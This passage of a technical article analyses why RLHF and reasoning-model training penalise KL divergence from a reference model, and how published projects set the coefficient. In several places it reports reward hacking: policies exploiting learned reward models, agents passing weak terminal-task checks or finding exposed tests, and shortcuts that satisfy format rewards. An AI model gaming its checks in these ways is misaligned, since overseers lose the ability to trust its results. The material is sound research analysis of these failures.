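However, statisticians usually temper in the opposite direction. When they suspect that their model is wrong, they choose an η below 1 to give the data less weight, which corresponds to a β above 1. A coefficient of 0.02 means η = 50, which gives the reward model fifty times the weight it would have at η = 1, even though doubts about it are a reason to give it less.

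Sharpening has a precedent in research on Bayesian neural networks, which often predict better with a "cold" posterior, one more concentrated than Bayes' rule prescribes. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) attributes this to the curation of standard datasets. If an image enters a dataset only when several labelers agree, its one recorded label stands for several and deserves extra weight. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) similarly argues that the usual models assume more label noise than there is. But *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) found that cold posteriors were not necessary for good performance, and that the effect came largely from data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples).

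The curation argument applies poorly to human preferences. InstructGPT's labelers agreed only about 73% of the time, so one recorded choice is hardly equivalent to fifty unanimous ones. When the curation study added noise to its labels, the advantage of cold posteriors disappeared and eventually reversed.

Tempering also removes most of the Bayesian justification's content. If researchers may pick whichever β works best, they would set it the same way under the reliability justification. The two justifications still imply different coefficients as the reward model improves. A correct likelihood needs no tempering, so under the Bayesian justification η and β should both return to 1. If the penalty only guards against errors, β should shrink toward zero.

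| Justification | Anchor | What β depends on | Can β be zero? | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty keeps the reward reliable | A policy whose responses resemble the reward model's training data | The reward model's errors, judged by where the gold reward peaks | Yes, if the reward has no errors to exploit | The best β does not fall as the reward model improves, or the penalty still improves the gold reward when the proxy is error-free |
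| The penalty is a trust region | The recent policy | The size and instability of updates | Yes, if something else keeps updates small | Different values of β lead to different policies however long training lasts |
| The penalty makes training Bayesian inference | The model before it saw the evidence | What the reward means as evidence: β = 1 for log probabilities, adjusted only for calibration | No, even with a perfect reward | The best β is far from the calibrated value, or removing the penalty from an accurate reward loses nothing that people want |

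## How is the coefficient set when the reward is a learned model?

Researchers who train on a learned reward usually choose the coefficient by trial and error or by limiting the total KL divergence, and they seldom explain the value they chose. The main projects discussed here, from 2019 to 2024, report coefficients from 0.001 to 0.4. The values vary partly because the penalties differed in strength and partly because the projects measured reward and divergence differently.

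### Fixed coefficients and KL targets

Ziegler and colleagues used both approaches. When they trained models to summarize, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In the style experiments, they instead used a controller that adjusted β to hold the KL divergence at 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. An experiment with the review classifier had a target of 8 nats. Ziegler and colleagues give no reason for any of these values.

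The stated reason for the controller was to make runs with different random seeds comparable. It changes β by at most 2% per batch, so β can change tenfold in about 116 batches. A run had roughly 1,950 batches, so the starting value of β soon stops mattering. Because the controller solved a problem of experimental design, it would have been useful whatever the penalty was for.

The fixed coefficients and the targets imply penalties of very different strength. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward to a variance of 1 under the reference policy, so the formula β = s/√(2K) applies with s = 1 if the scores are roughly normal. An optimum at 6 nats then requires β = 0.29, and one at 10 nats requires β = 0.22. The fixed coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 would put the optimum at about 50 and 560 nats.

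Length doesn't explain the gap, even though summaries could run to 75 tokens and the style continuations to only 24. The targets allow 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token, while the fixed coefficients allow 0.67 and 7.4. The policy that wrote "pls halp" in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment had moved about 5 nats per token. At β = 0.03, something other than the penalty must have kept the policy from moving that far, most likely the length of training.

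A limit on total distance fits the reliability justification. Under that justification, the limit should also depend on the reward model, but Ziegler and colleagues report one target per task for reward models trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons. This is weak evidence against the justification, because Aouad and colleagues' rule would raise the limit by only about 1.4 nats for four times as much data. The Bayesian justification fits less well, because a controller changes the coefficient during the run, so the weight given to the reward as evidence depends on how far the policy happens to have moved.

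Holding every run at the same KL divergence also hides part of the benefit of a better reward model. In the earlier illustrative curves, the gold reward peaked at 55 nats with the worse reward model and at 148 nats with the better one. At 10 nats, the better model's gold reward is only 0.17 higher, but if each policy trains to its own peak, the difference is about 1.0. An experiment at a fixed, small KL divergence could therefore lead researchers to conclude that more preference data hardly matters.

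### Sweeps judged by people

Stiennon and colleagues list the coefficient and the final KL divergence for each of their PPO policies. The policy and the reward model are the same size in every row. If scores under the reference policy were normally distributed with the spread shown in the last column, the run's final KL divergence would be exactly optimal.

| Reward model | Comparisons it learned from | β | Final KL divergence (nats) | Implied spread of scores |
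|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 1.3B | 11,000 | 0.35 | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| Third version, 1.3B | 47,000 | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.28 |
| Third version, 1.3B | 47,000 | 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.30 |
| Third version, 1.3B | 47,000 | 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.31 |
| Final version, 1.3B | 65,000 | 0.05 | 18.0 | 0.30 |
| Final version, 6.7B | 65,000 | 0.05 | 14.0 | 0.26 |

Apart from the first row, the implied spread is nearly constant, so the final KL divergence was roughly proportional to 1/β². The value of the spread may mean little, since training stops before reaching the optimum. But the consistent pattern across the other rows suggests that β controlled how far these policies moved, even though the number of training steps also limited them.

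We can combine this with Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning to estimate how precisely one has to set β. If the KL divergence is proportional to 1/β², a policy trained with coefficient β achieves a fraction

x · (1 − log x), with x = β_best / β

of the largest possible gain in gold reward. A coefficient twice the best value achieves 85% of the gain, and one half the best value achieves 61%. At a third of the best value the policy is worse than the untrained model. These two regularities come from different experiments, so the percentages are only rough, but they suggest that too large a coefficient is a much cheaper mistake than one that is too small by the same factor.

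The final policies used β = 0.05. Stiennon and colleagues don't say why, although they describe choosing the reward model's learning rate from at least seven values and comparing three to ten random seeds. Their practice fits the reliability justification in one respect. About 12,000 of the final reward model's 65,000 comparisons included a summary from one of the three earlier policies in the table, so the final policies stayed within the range of distances the reward model was trained on.

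The coefficient fell from 0.35 to 0.05 as the reward model improved, which is the direction the reliability justification predicts. But it fell sevenfold, whereas Aouad and colleagues' rule would predict a fall of about 15% for this increase in data. The researchers also used 0.05 for two versions of the reward model and for two sizes, so they don't seem to have adjusted the coefficient to the accuracy of each one.

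InstructGPT reports the clearest sweep of the coefficient, with people rating each model's responses on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Choosing β by human ratings follows from the reliability justification, and the poor ratings at 0 are good evidence that the penalty helped. They don't show that it was necessary, because an unpenalized run that stopped sooner might have done as well if Gao and colleagues' comparison with early stopping applies here.

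The main InstructGPT runs used a KL coefficient β of 0.02 for policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all trained against 6-billion-parameter reward models. Using the same β for all three is reasonable if β should depend on the reward model's errors. It is also consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In InstructGPT, raising β as high as 2, a hundred times the usual value, with the original pretrained model as the reference did not eliminate the model's drop in scores on reading-comprehension benchmarks, and it reduced the reward considerably. One possible reason is that the penalty measures divergence only on the training prompts, which were mostly requests from customers. A policy can stay close to the reference on those prompts and still change on a benchmark's questions. Mixing in updates on pretraining text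 worked better, perhaps because it acts directly on a much wider range of text.

The other experiment varied the learning rate. Without the pretraining updates, every run with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. These runs used PPO's clipping and presumably the usual reference penalty, so neither was enough to prevent large, destructive updates. The researchers chose a lower learning rate. If the penalty were mainly meant to stabilize training, one would expect them to raise β instead.

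### A coefficient close to zero

Anthropic's researchers used a coefficient of 0.001 in 2022, when they trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless. They wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary", because the KL divergence was typically below 100 nats. At 100 nats, the penalty is 0.1. Their reward was the preference model's score in log-odds, where a difference of 0.1 corresponds to people preferring one response 52.5% of the time. An improvement that people would barely notice could therefore offset the penalty for moving 100 nats from the reference.

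They included the penalty because earlier work had done so, and gave no reason for the coefficient's value. On the reward's scale, they said there was no good reason, apart from precedent, to use the preference model's score directly.

Setting β = 0.001 is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian justification, because the optimum then counts each judgment a thousand times and the prior hardly matters. It is easier to reconcile with the reliability justification, because the researchers had other ways to limit overoptimization, such as large preference models and fresh comparisons.

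InstructGPT's poor result with a coefficient of zero does not contradict this, although both projects measured reward in log-odds. They differed in reward model size, data and training length, any of which could change the best coefficient. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, for instance, found that a small coefficient worked better with a larger reward model.

### Discarding runs that move too far

Some researchers apply a limit on KL divergence after training. de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to write in several styles at once, such as negative and informal. The reward came from classifiers they had trained to recognize each style. They used PPO with an adaptive KL controller from the open-source library TRL and searched for the best initial coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4.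 They then discarded any run that finished with a KL divergence of more than 20 nats from the original model, because in their experience larger divergences went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

In effect this is a KL budget based on experience. Such a budget makes sense if distance from the starting model is a sign of reward hacking, but little sense as a trust region, which doesn't limit the total distance. The figure of 20 nats has no general significance, because it amounts to 0.8 nats per token in a 25-token response and 0.1 in a 200-token one. A smaller divergence doesn't guarantee good text either. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher appeared in policies limited to 20 nats, and in a weaker form at 10.

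If Gao and colleagues' result holds here, discarding whole runs is also wasteful. A run that ends at a KL of 40 nats passed through 20 nats earlier, and an earlier checkpoint might have been as good as the final policy of a run with a larger coefficient.

The experiment also shows how easily a change to the reward can change the penalty's relative strength. De Langis and colleagues compared several ways of turning the classifiers' outputs into a reward. One used each classifier's probability, between 0 and 1, and another gave 1 if the probability was at least one half and −1 otherwise. Averaged over two styles, a perfect response scores 1 more than a completely wrong one in the first version and 2 more in the second. With β = 0.3, these gaps multiply the reference policy's odds of giving the perfect response rather than the wrong one by 28 and 786, respectively.

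The policies produced both target styles 38.5% of the time with the probabilities and 56.8% of the time with the two-valued reward. The researchers had expected a clearer signal to help, and it may have, but part of the improvement could come from effectively halving β. The adaptive controller should reduce this effect, because it raises the coefficient when a stronger reward moves the policy further. Another version divided each classifier's output by a temperature. If every classifier has the same temperature, this has the same optimum as multiplying β by that temperature.

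### Comparing algorithms at equal distance

Researchers who compare training algorithms have a different reason to control the KL divergence. An algorithm can earn more reward just by moving further from the reference, so a fair test needs policies at similar distances from it. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* that their algorithm, APA, scored consistently higher than PPO while ending at a comparable KL divergence from the initial model.

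APA replaces PPO's clipped objective with a squared error between the policy's log-probability for each token and a target. The target is the initial model's log-probability plus the token's advantage divided by the coefficient. The coefficient is the only major setting that controls the KL divergence, whereas PPO also needs clipping ranges and settings for the KL controller.

Comparing algorithms at equal KL divergence is reasonable when they are as similar as these, but it would be misleading for best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues found needs far less KL divergence for the same gain. In all such comparisons, researchers set the coefficient only to reach the chosen KL divergence, so readers can infer little from the reported values about what the researchers think the penalty is for.

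### When a controller overshoots

Zhu and colleagues also observe that PPO's performance occasionally drops suddenly during training, and that APA is less prone to this. Among the many possible causes of a drop is an adaptive controller, which can cause one even when the reward model and the code are working correctly.

Suppose the target is 10 nats, β is 0.05, and the policy has reached 20 nats. The penalty is then 1 point of reward. As long as the KL divergence stays more than 20% above the target, the controller raises β by 2% after every batch. If the policy responds so slowly that this continues for 100 batches, β reaches 0.36 and the penalty at 20 nats is 7.2 points. Training then pushes the policy back toward the reference, even if this gives up much of the reward it has gained. Once the KL divergence falls below the target, the controller can lower β by at most 2% per batch, so the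 policy may stay too close to the reference for some time.

Whether this does harm depends on where the gold reward peaks. If the policy had begun to exploit the reward model, quality might improve as the proxy reward falls. If 20 nats was still within the useful range, the controller would undo real progress to meet an arbitrary target. Someone who sees the proxy reward fall should therefore check β and the KL divergence before concluding that training is unstable.

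### What the KL curve can reveal about bugs

The KL divergence also helps find bugs in the code. The average log-ratio over the policy's own responses can fall below zero by chance in a small batch, but a persistently negative average means the responses don't come from the distribution the software is scoring. For example, suppose the reference gives two responses equally often and the policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time. The true divergence is 0.37 nats. If a bug makes the software sample from the reference instead of the policy, the average log-ratio is −0.51.

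However, a normal KL curve doesn't show that training is going well. A change to Ziegler and colleagues' code once reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was trained toward the lowest ratings while staying close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model learned to write only those, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem afterwards.

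When the reward's sign is flipped, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(−r/β). If scores under the reference policy are distributed symmetrically, this policy has the same KL divergence from the reference as the intended optimum. The penalty kept the text fluent, as intended, but a model can write fluently and still be optimized for the opposite of what people want.

### Why published coefficients are hard to compare

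The most obvious obstacle to comparing coefficients between projects is the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward to keep its scale consistent across training, whereas Stiennon and colleagues left their scores in log-odds, so the same coefficient can have different effects in the two projects.

The temperature of the reference policy also affects the strength of the penalty. Before training, Ziegler and colleagues divided the model's logits, the raw scores from which it calculates token probabilities, by a temperature below 1, which widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. A token that is 100 times less likely than the most likely token at a temperature of 1 is about 720 times less likely at 0.7, the temperature for Reddit posts, and 10,000 times less likely at 0.5, the temperature for news articles. Making the two tokens equally likely means changing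 their log-odds by 4.6 nats at a temperature of 1, 6.6 at 0.7 and 9.2 at 0.5. The penalty was therefore stronger for news articles than for Reddit posts by more than their coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 suggest.

Some objectives use the sum of the log-ratios over a response, as this article does, and others could use the mean over tokens. For a 50-token response, a coefficient of 0.05 on the sum is equivalent to 2.5 on the mean. When response length varies, the policy can also reduce a mean penalty by padding its responses. If a 50-token response has a total log-ratio of 10 nats, the mean is 0.2 nats per token. Adding 50 filler tokens to which the policy and the reference assign equal probability halves the mean to 0.1.

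The policy from which distance is measured can also differ. Zhu and colleagues compare APA with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which has a similar coefficient but measures distance from the previous round's policy. Repeated rounds therefore keep moving the policy, as reference resets do, and they attribute AWR's instability when training on fresh samples to this movement. A coefficient from a run with resets can likewise be interpreted only alongside the reset schedule.

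### Penalties in the reward and in the loss

Two implementations can match on all of these points and still apply different penalties. Zhu and colleagues explain that PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward before estimating advantages. Other implementations instead add an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiate it directly.

Putting the penalty in the reward has a different effect from adding a separate penalty for each token to the loss. Suppose the reference and the policy both choose between two opening words with equal probability. After the first opening the policy writes just as the reference would, and after the second it diverges by 5 nats. With the penalty in the reward, the second opening earns 5β less, so training makes it rarer. With separate token penalties in the loss, the choice of opening incurs no penalty because the two policies agree about it, so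 training reduces the divergence only by changing the later tokens.

The choice of estimator can matter even more. Let u be a response's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. Researchers commonly use three estimates of the KL divergence from a sampled response:

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ · (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

The average of k1 over the policy's responses is the KL divergence by definition. The average of k3 is also the KL divergence if the policy can produce every response the reference can, because u then averages 1. The average of k2 approximates the KL divergence only when the two policies are close.

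For monitoring, k3 has an advantage over k1 because it is never negative and is usually much less noisy when the policies are close. For example, suppose the reference gives two responses equally often and the policy gives them 60% and 40% of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.020 nats, and the standard deviation over single responses is 0.199 for k1 and 0.005 for k3.

An accurate estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. Differentiating k1 in the loss gives the gradient of log π, which is zero on average, so the penalty has no average effect. Differentiating k2 gives the average of log(π/π_ref) times the gradient of log π, which is the exact gradient of the KL divergence. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π).

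When the estimate is part of the reward, by contrast, training treats it as a fixed penalty on each response, and only k1 gives the right gradient. Both k2 and k3 assign a large penalty to a response that is much less likely under the policy than under the reference, which discourages the policy from producing it again.

The next table shows the size of these effects when there are two possible responses, each one token long. The reference produces each response 50% of the time, and the policy produces the first one 90% of the time. The gradient is with respect to the probability of the first response, and a positive number means the penalty pushes that probability back toward 50%.

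| Estimator | Average estimate (true value 0.37) | Gradient from a penalty in the reward (correct value 2.20) | Gradient from a penalty in the loss (correct value 2.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.37 | 2.20 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.28 | −1.12 | 2.20 |
| k3 | 0.37 | −2.25 | 4.44 |

The penalty pushes the policy away from the reference when k3 is in the reward, and toward it, but twice as hard as it should, when k3 is in the loss. When the policy is close to the reference, k3 in the loss gives nearly the correct gradient, so the difference may go unnoticed early in training.

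APA's squared error is similar to k2. When the samples come from the current policy, its gradient is proportional to the gradient of the average advantage minus the coefficient times the per-token KL divergence. APA therefore penalizes the reverse KL divergence, although its loss has no explicit KL term.

For the reliability justification, the forward divergence is a poor substitute for the usual penalty. Suppose the reference gives an overrated response one time in a thousand, and the reward model scores it 3 points above the only alternative. With β = 1, the optimal policy under the usual penalty gives the overrated response 2% of the time. If the loss uses k3 with the same coefficient, the optimal policy gives it 67% of the time, because the forward divergence hardly penalizes making rare responses more common. Readers of a methods section that reports only "β = 1" couldn't tell which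 penalty was used.

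## Why do many reasoning and agent recipes leave the penalty out?

Many recent models train on verifiable rewards, which come from a check instead of a model of people's preferences. The check might compare a math answer with the known solution or run a program against tests. Lambert describes the training loop as the same one RLHF uses, but many of these recipes set β to zero.

Replacing the reward model with a check is a kind of natural experiment on why researchers use the penalty. If they use it because learned rewards are unreliable, they should drop it once the check is in place. A more accurate reward is no reason to drop it if its purpose is to steady training or preserve a prior. The experiment is poorly controlled, though, because responses also became much longer and the algorithms changed in the same period.

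### What the penalty does when answers are right or wrong

Suppose a correct response earns 1, any other response earns 0, and the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time. The optimal policy is the reward-tilted reference, which multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so the optimal policy is right 99.6% of the time. At smaller β, it is practically the reference policy with its wrong responses removed. Its KL divergence from the reference is then log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, the minimum for any policy that is always right. At β = 0.001 the penalty for moving that far is 0.0046, negligible next to a reward of 1.

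A tiny coefficient suits the Bayesian justification when the reward is correctness, although it did not with preference scores. Conditioning on correctness gives correct responses a likelihood of 1 and wrong ones a likelihood of 0, and exp(r/β) approaches the same ratio as β approaches zero. But when β is exactly zero, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, including one that has memorized a single solution and lost all the others. This is a problem for the Bayesian justification only if training without a penalty ends up far from the reference policy's distribution over correct answers.

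Whether drifting from the starting model does harm depends on the algorithm. In the three-response example, repeatedly resetting the reference drove the policy toward the overrated response C. With an accurate check, each exact round multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the policy approaches the starting model's distribution conditioned on the response being correct. Drift does no harm on that problem.

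Ordinary gradient steps favor correct solutions that are already more common. Suppose the reference gives one correct solution 8% of the time, another 2%, and a wrong answer 90%, and each response has its own adjustable score. A plain policy gradient raises each correct score in proportion to how often the policy already gives that response. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, the rarer solution makes up about 1% of its correct responses, down from 20%. This policy is 0.18 nats further from the reference than the closest policy with the same accuracy. At β = 0.001, the penalty on that extra distance is about 0.0002, so it would do little to restore the rarer solution.

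### How the term disappeared

The standard algorithm for this kind of training, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), included a KL penalty when *DeepSeekMath* introduced it in 2024. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This replaces the separate network that PPO trains to predict rewards. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the original objective, which has PPO's clipping and a reference penalty in the loss, estimated with k3.

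Dividing by the standard deviation changes the effective size of β from one prompt to the next. If half the group is correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a coefficient of 0.001 is equivalent to 0.0005 on the raw reward. If one response in a hundred is correct, it is equivalent to only 0.0001. The penalty is weakest on prompts that the policy nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. Dr. GRPO, which Ackermann and colleagues used for their school mathematics experiments, removes this normalization, so the same β gives a penalty of different strength there.

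According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used β = 0.001 and periodically reset the reference to the current policy. So even this early recipe did not keep the model near its original starting point for the whole run.

DAPO, a widely used 2025 refinement of GRPO, removed the penalty. It also raised the upper clipping limit, averaged the loss over tokens instead of responses, and discarded prompts on which the sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect. Its success shows that training can work without the penalty, but not how much the removal contributed. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the recipes that followed, and say the general aim was to let the policy move further from the base model.

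The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) says the researchers removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". They did this in a stage of training on mathematics, science, code and problems that call for tools, where judge models or evaluation systems mark each outcome right or wrong. The hyperparameters for this stage include "β = 2", which limits how far the probabilities computed during training may differ from those computed when the responses were generated, and is not a KL penalty coefficient.

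According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the objective in Kimi K1.5 and K2 contains a log-ratio between the policy and an earlier policy that is updated throughout training. In this report's terms, that makes it a trust region and not a reference penalty. This could explain why accounts of the Kimi models seem to contradict one another. Lambert says that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy, while Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi report as an example of keeping the penalty for stability.

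### A measured trade-off in training agents

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained open models to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal, and its final KL coefficient is 0. Lambert, who worked on the project, says that in the team's measurements a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

The penalty did stabilize training, but Ivison and colleagues found better ways to do this. Their runs had often collapsed after about 300 steps. They computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, sampled more responses per prompt, and made the system that hosts the terminals more reliable. Reducing noise from that system could determine whether a run collapsed at 300 steps or trained smoothly to 1,000.

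These fixes address a problem that distance from the starting model barely measures. One program generates the responses and another computes the gradients, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Generation also runs a few updates behind training. If the two probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction on every token, the probability of a 1,000-token response is off by a factor of about 21,000. Lambert reports that instabilities in the project grew once a task took more than 10 turns and were absent below 5 turns. The recipe therefore masks tokens whose two probabilities differ too much, and this mask acts as a trust region around the policy that produced the samples.

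Ivison and colleagues also evaluated their models every 100 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best score on one of their benchmarks. This is early stopping, which protected quality just as well as the KL penalty did in Gao and colleagues' sweep. Early stopping is much easier with verifiable tasks, because anyone can find the best checkpoint by running the checks on problems held back from training, whereas RLHF requires new human ratings.

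Some agent recipes still use the penalty. For example, *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which trains models to avoid unnecessary tool calls, penalizes KL divergence from a reference model in its general objective.

### Speed, length and memory

The reliability justification predicts the move to β = 0, but developers might also drop the penalty simply to train faster, which is the only reason *GLM-5* gives. Even a coefficient of 0.001, which barely changes the optimum, might slow training, partly because the penalty grows with response length. A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over a 50-token summary and 200 nats over a 20,000-token chain of reasoning. At β = 0.001, the penalties are 0.0005 and 0.2, and the second is a fifth of the reward for a correct answer.

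If the penalty is part of the reward, it can also discourage long responses, because each extra token is another chance to diverge from the reference model. Huang and colleagues say that reasoning recipes often put the penalty in the loss to avoid this. But the penalty still pulls each token back toward the reference model, which may never have reasoned at such length. Someone who wants the model to learn a new way of reasoning therefore has a reason to drop the penalty, whether or not the reward can be trusted.

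The penalty also requires storing and running a reference model. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, and one of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140. Running time seems a weaker reason to leave the penalty out. In mathematics experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, generating a batch of responses took 7.4 seconds on average and updating the policy took 0.06 seconds. Scoring the same responses with a reference model requires no gradients, so it should take less time than the update and add under 1% to the total.

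Since all of these motives are reasons to drop the penalty, the popularity of β = 0 is weak evidence for any one justification. The school mathematics experiment by Ackermann and colleagues is stronger evidence because it changed only the source of the reward. The penalty helped when the reward came from a language-model judge but not when it came from a rule. The reliability justification predicts that difference, and speed and memory can't explain it.

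### Checks that reward the wrong thing

Verifiable rewards can still be wrong, though Lambert calls them much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. Before their final training runs, Ivison and colleagues had a language model audit 14,601 automatically generated terminal tasks. It flagged 76.4% for checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, and another 10.9% for leaving the answer or the tests where the agent could find them. It found problems in all but 7.7% of the tasks.

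In response, the team repaired the tasks, mostly by writing stricter checks, and dropped those it couldn't repair. On one benchmark, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 49.4% before this training, 59.8% after training on the original tasks, and 65.6% after training on the repaired set. The original tasks were evidently still useful, and a weak check does harm only if the policy finds a way around it. Ivison and colleagues think the repairs helped by making the model less likely to rely on shortcuts.

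A KL penalty would have been a poor substitute for the repairs, because it does little against exploits that the reference model already tends to produce, as with the carbon-heavy molecules in *Sequence Tutor*. Suppose the reference model solves a task properly 1% of the time and finds a shortcut that passes the check 5% of the time. Both earn full reward, so under the optimal policy the shortcut remains five times as likely as the proper solution for every positive β. As β approaches zero, the policy's rate of taking the shortcut approaches 83%.

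Format rewards are especially easy to satisfy without doing the intended work. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that had to write its observations between a pair of tags before answering. It sometimes left the tags empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses repeated the tags.

Even when every answer is checked correctly, training may not improve everything the researchers care about. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a penalty on MATH, a set of competition problems, and grouped the test questions by how well the model did on similar ones before training. On the hardest group, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest group, it rose from 83.0% to 87.0% and then to 87.9% at the same points. They interpret this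 as a form of reward hacking, in which the policy collects reward on easy questions at the expense of hard ones. The term fits loosely, since no individual answer received the wrong reward, but the result shows that an average reward can hide a loss on some questions.

### Runs that failed without a penalty

The visual-spatial researchers also tried removing the reference penalty, and training easily collapsed. A coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. They suggest the cause may be specific to their kind of problem.

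Such a small coefficient seems unlikely to work by changing the optimum, since at β = 0.0001 a policy could move 1,000 nats and lose only 0.1 in reward. The penalty may instead matter when the reward provides no guidance. If every response in a GRPO group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the penalty supplies the only gradient, so even a weak penalty can counteract accumulated drift. Another possible explanation is that the run used the k3 estimator, as GRPO normally does. When a sampled token is 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference, k3 is about 9,990, and multiplying it by 0.0001 gives a penalty of about 1. The penalty would then have been negligible for most tokens and severe for a few. Either mechanism would make the penalty a stabilizer, even with a reliable reward.

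Huang and colleagues studied a slower kind of failure. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and tracked its accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems not in the training data. The training reward kept rising, but AIME24 accuracy peaked and then fell. The reward was correct for each training answer, so the policy must have been learning solution patterns that did not carry over to new problems.

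They went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference, and continued training with different coefficients. With β = 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With β = 1, the policy stayed stable but stopped improving. Using the original base model as the reference was worse, and performance deteriorated rapidly. That result is easier to explain if the best reference is whichever policy has so far done well on problems outside the training set than if the base model is a prior that training should preserve.

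Raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL divergence from the reference, but the forward divergence fell much more slowly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the penalty fails because the reverse direction doesn't penalize a policy for no longer producing solutions that the reference would give.

This explanation is incomplete, because their main runs estimated the penalty with k3. If k3 is in the loss, its average gradient is that of the forward divergence, which penalizes the policy for abandoning solutions. Sampling could explain why the penalty still failed to preserve them. The estimate uses only the policy's own responses, so a solution the policy has almost stopped giving rarely appears in a batch and usually contributes nothing to the gradient. Runs with k2, which gives the gradient of the reverse divergence, showed the same instability and stagnation.

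Their method, ARMOR, puts the missing solutions back directly by making one response in each prompt's group a correct answer sampled from the reference policy. This alone stabilized training. To also raise the final accuracy, they computed PPO's probability ratios for a mixture of the policy and the reference, which widens the clipping range for tokens that are more likely under the reference. For example, if the mixture is 80% policy and the clipping limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 under the recent policy and 0.2 under the reference can rise to 0.022 before clipping takes effect, compared with 0.012 under the usual rule.

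The best DAPO checkpoint of Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 45.6% on three sets of mathematics problems, and further training with ARMOR raised the average to 54.3%. The researchers chose checkpoints by their AIME24 scores, which inflates the result on that set, but scores on the other two also improved. ARMOR worked better when they periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy. ARMOR removes the KL penalty but keeps a reference policy, which suggests that sampling from a good earlier model can be more useful than penalizing distance from it.

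### Keeping earlier abilities

Even when the reward is accurate, staying near the starting model can preserve abilities the reward doesn't measure. Training on mathematics can make a model worse at translation or conversation, and even a perfect check on mathematics would not detect the decline. Losing earlier abilities was the original concern in *Sequence Tutor*.

The case for dropping the penalty is stronger if reinforcement learning already causes little forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), as Lambert summarizes it, found that forgetting closely follows a model's KL divergence from the base model, measured on prompts from the new task (R² = 0.96 for a fitted curve). Among policies that solved the new task, reinforcement learning tended to find ones close to the base model, while supervised training moved further away. In an ablation, this difference came from training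 on the policy's own responses. Reinforcement learning also learns from bad responses, which supervised training doesn't, but that made no discernible difference.

The two-solution example shows why this might happen. The closest policy that is right 99% of the time is 2.2 nats from the reference, and plain policy gradient training ends 2.4 nats away. Supervised training on someone else's solution that the reference would write once in a million attempts moves the policy almost 14 nats away. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy already produces, so it tends to build on likely responses. Lambert also shows a log of an unpenalized run where the KL divergence rose at first and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing.

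In another study Lambert cites, researchers trained models to navigate from images using absolute directions such as north, then tested them with relative ones such as left. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training reduced it to 1.3%. This test measures how well a skill transfers when the rules change, which is related to forgetting but not the same as losing an unrelated ability.

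Training that tends to stay close to the base model may still drift from it, and a close correlation between divergence and forgetting does not show that reducing the divergence by other means would reduce forgetting equally. *RL's Razor* uses the forward KL divergence, which puts the base model first, and in the ARMOR experiments a larger β reduced the forward divergence much less than the reverse one. If forgetting tracks the forward divergence, the usual penalty may be a weak way to prevent forgetting.

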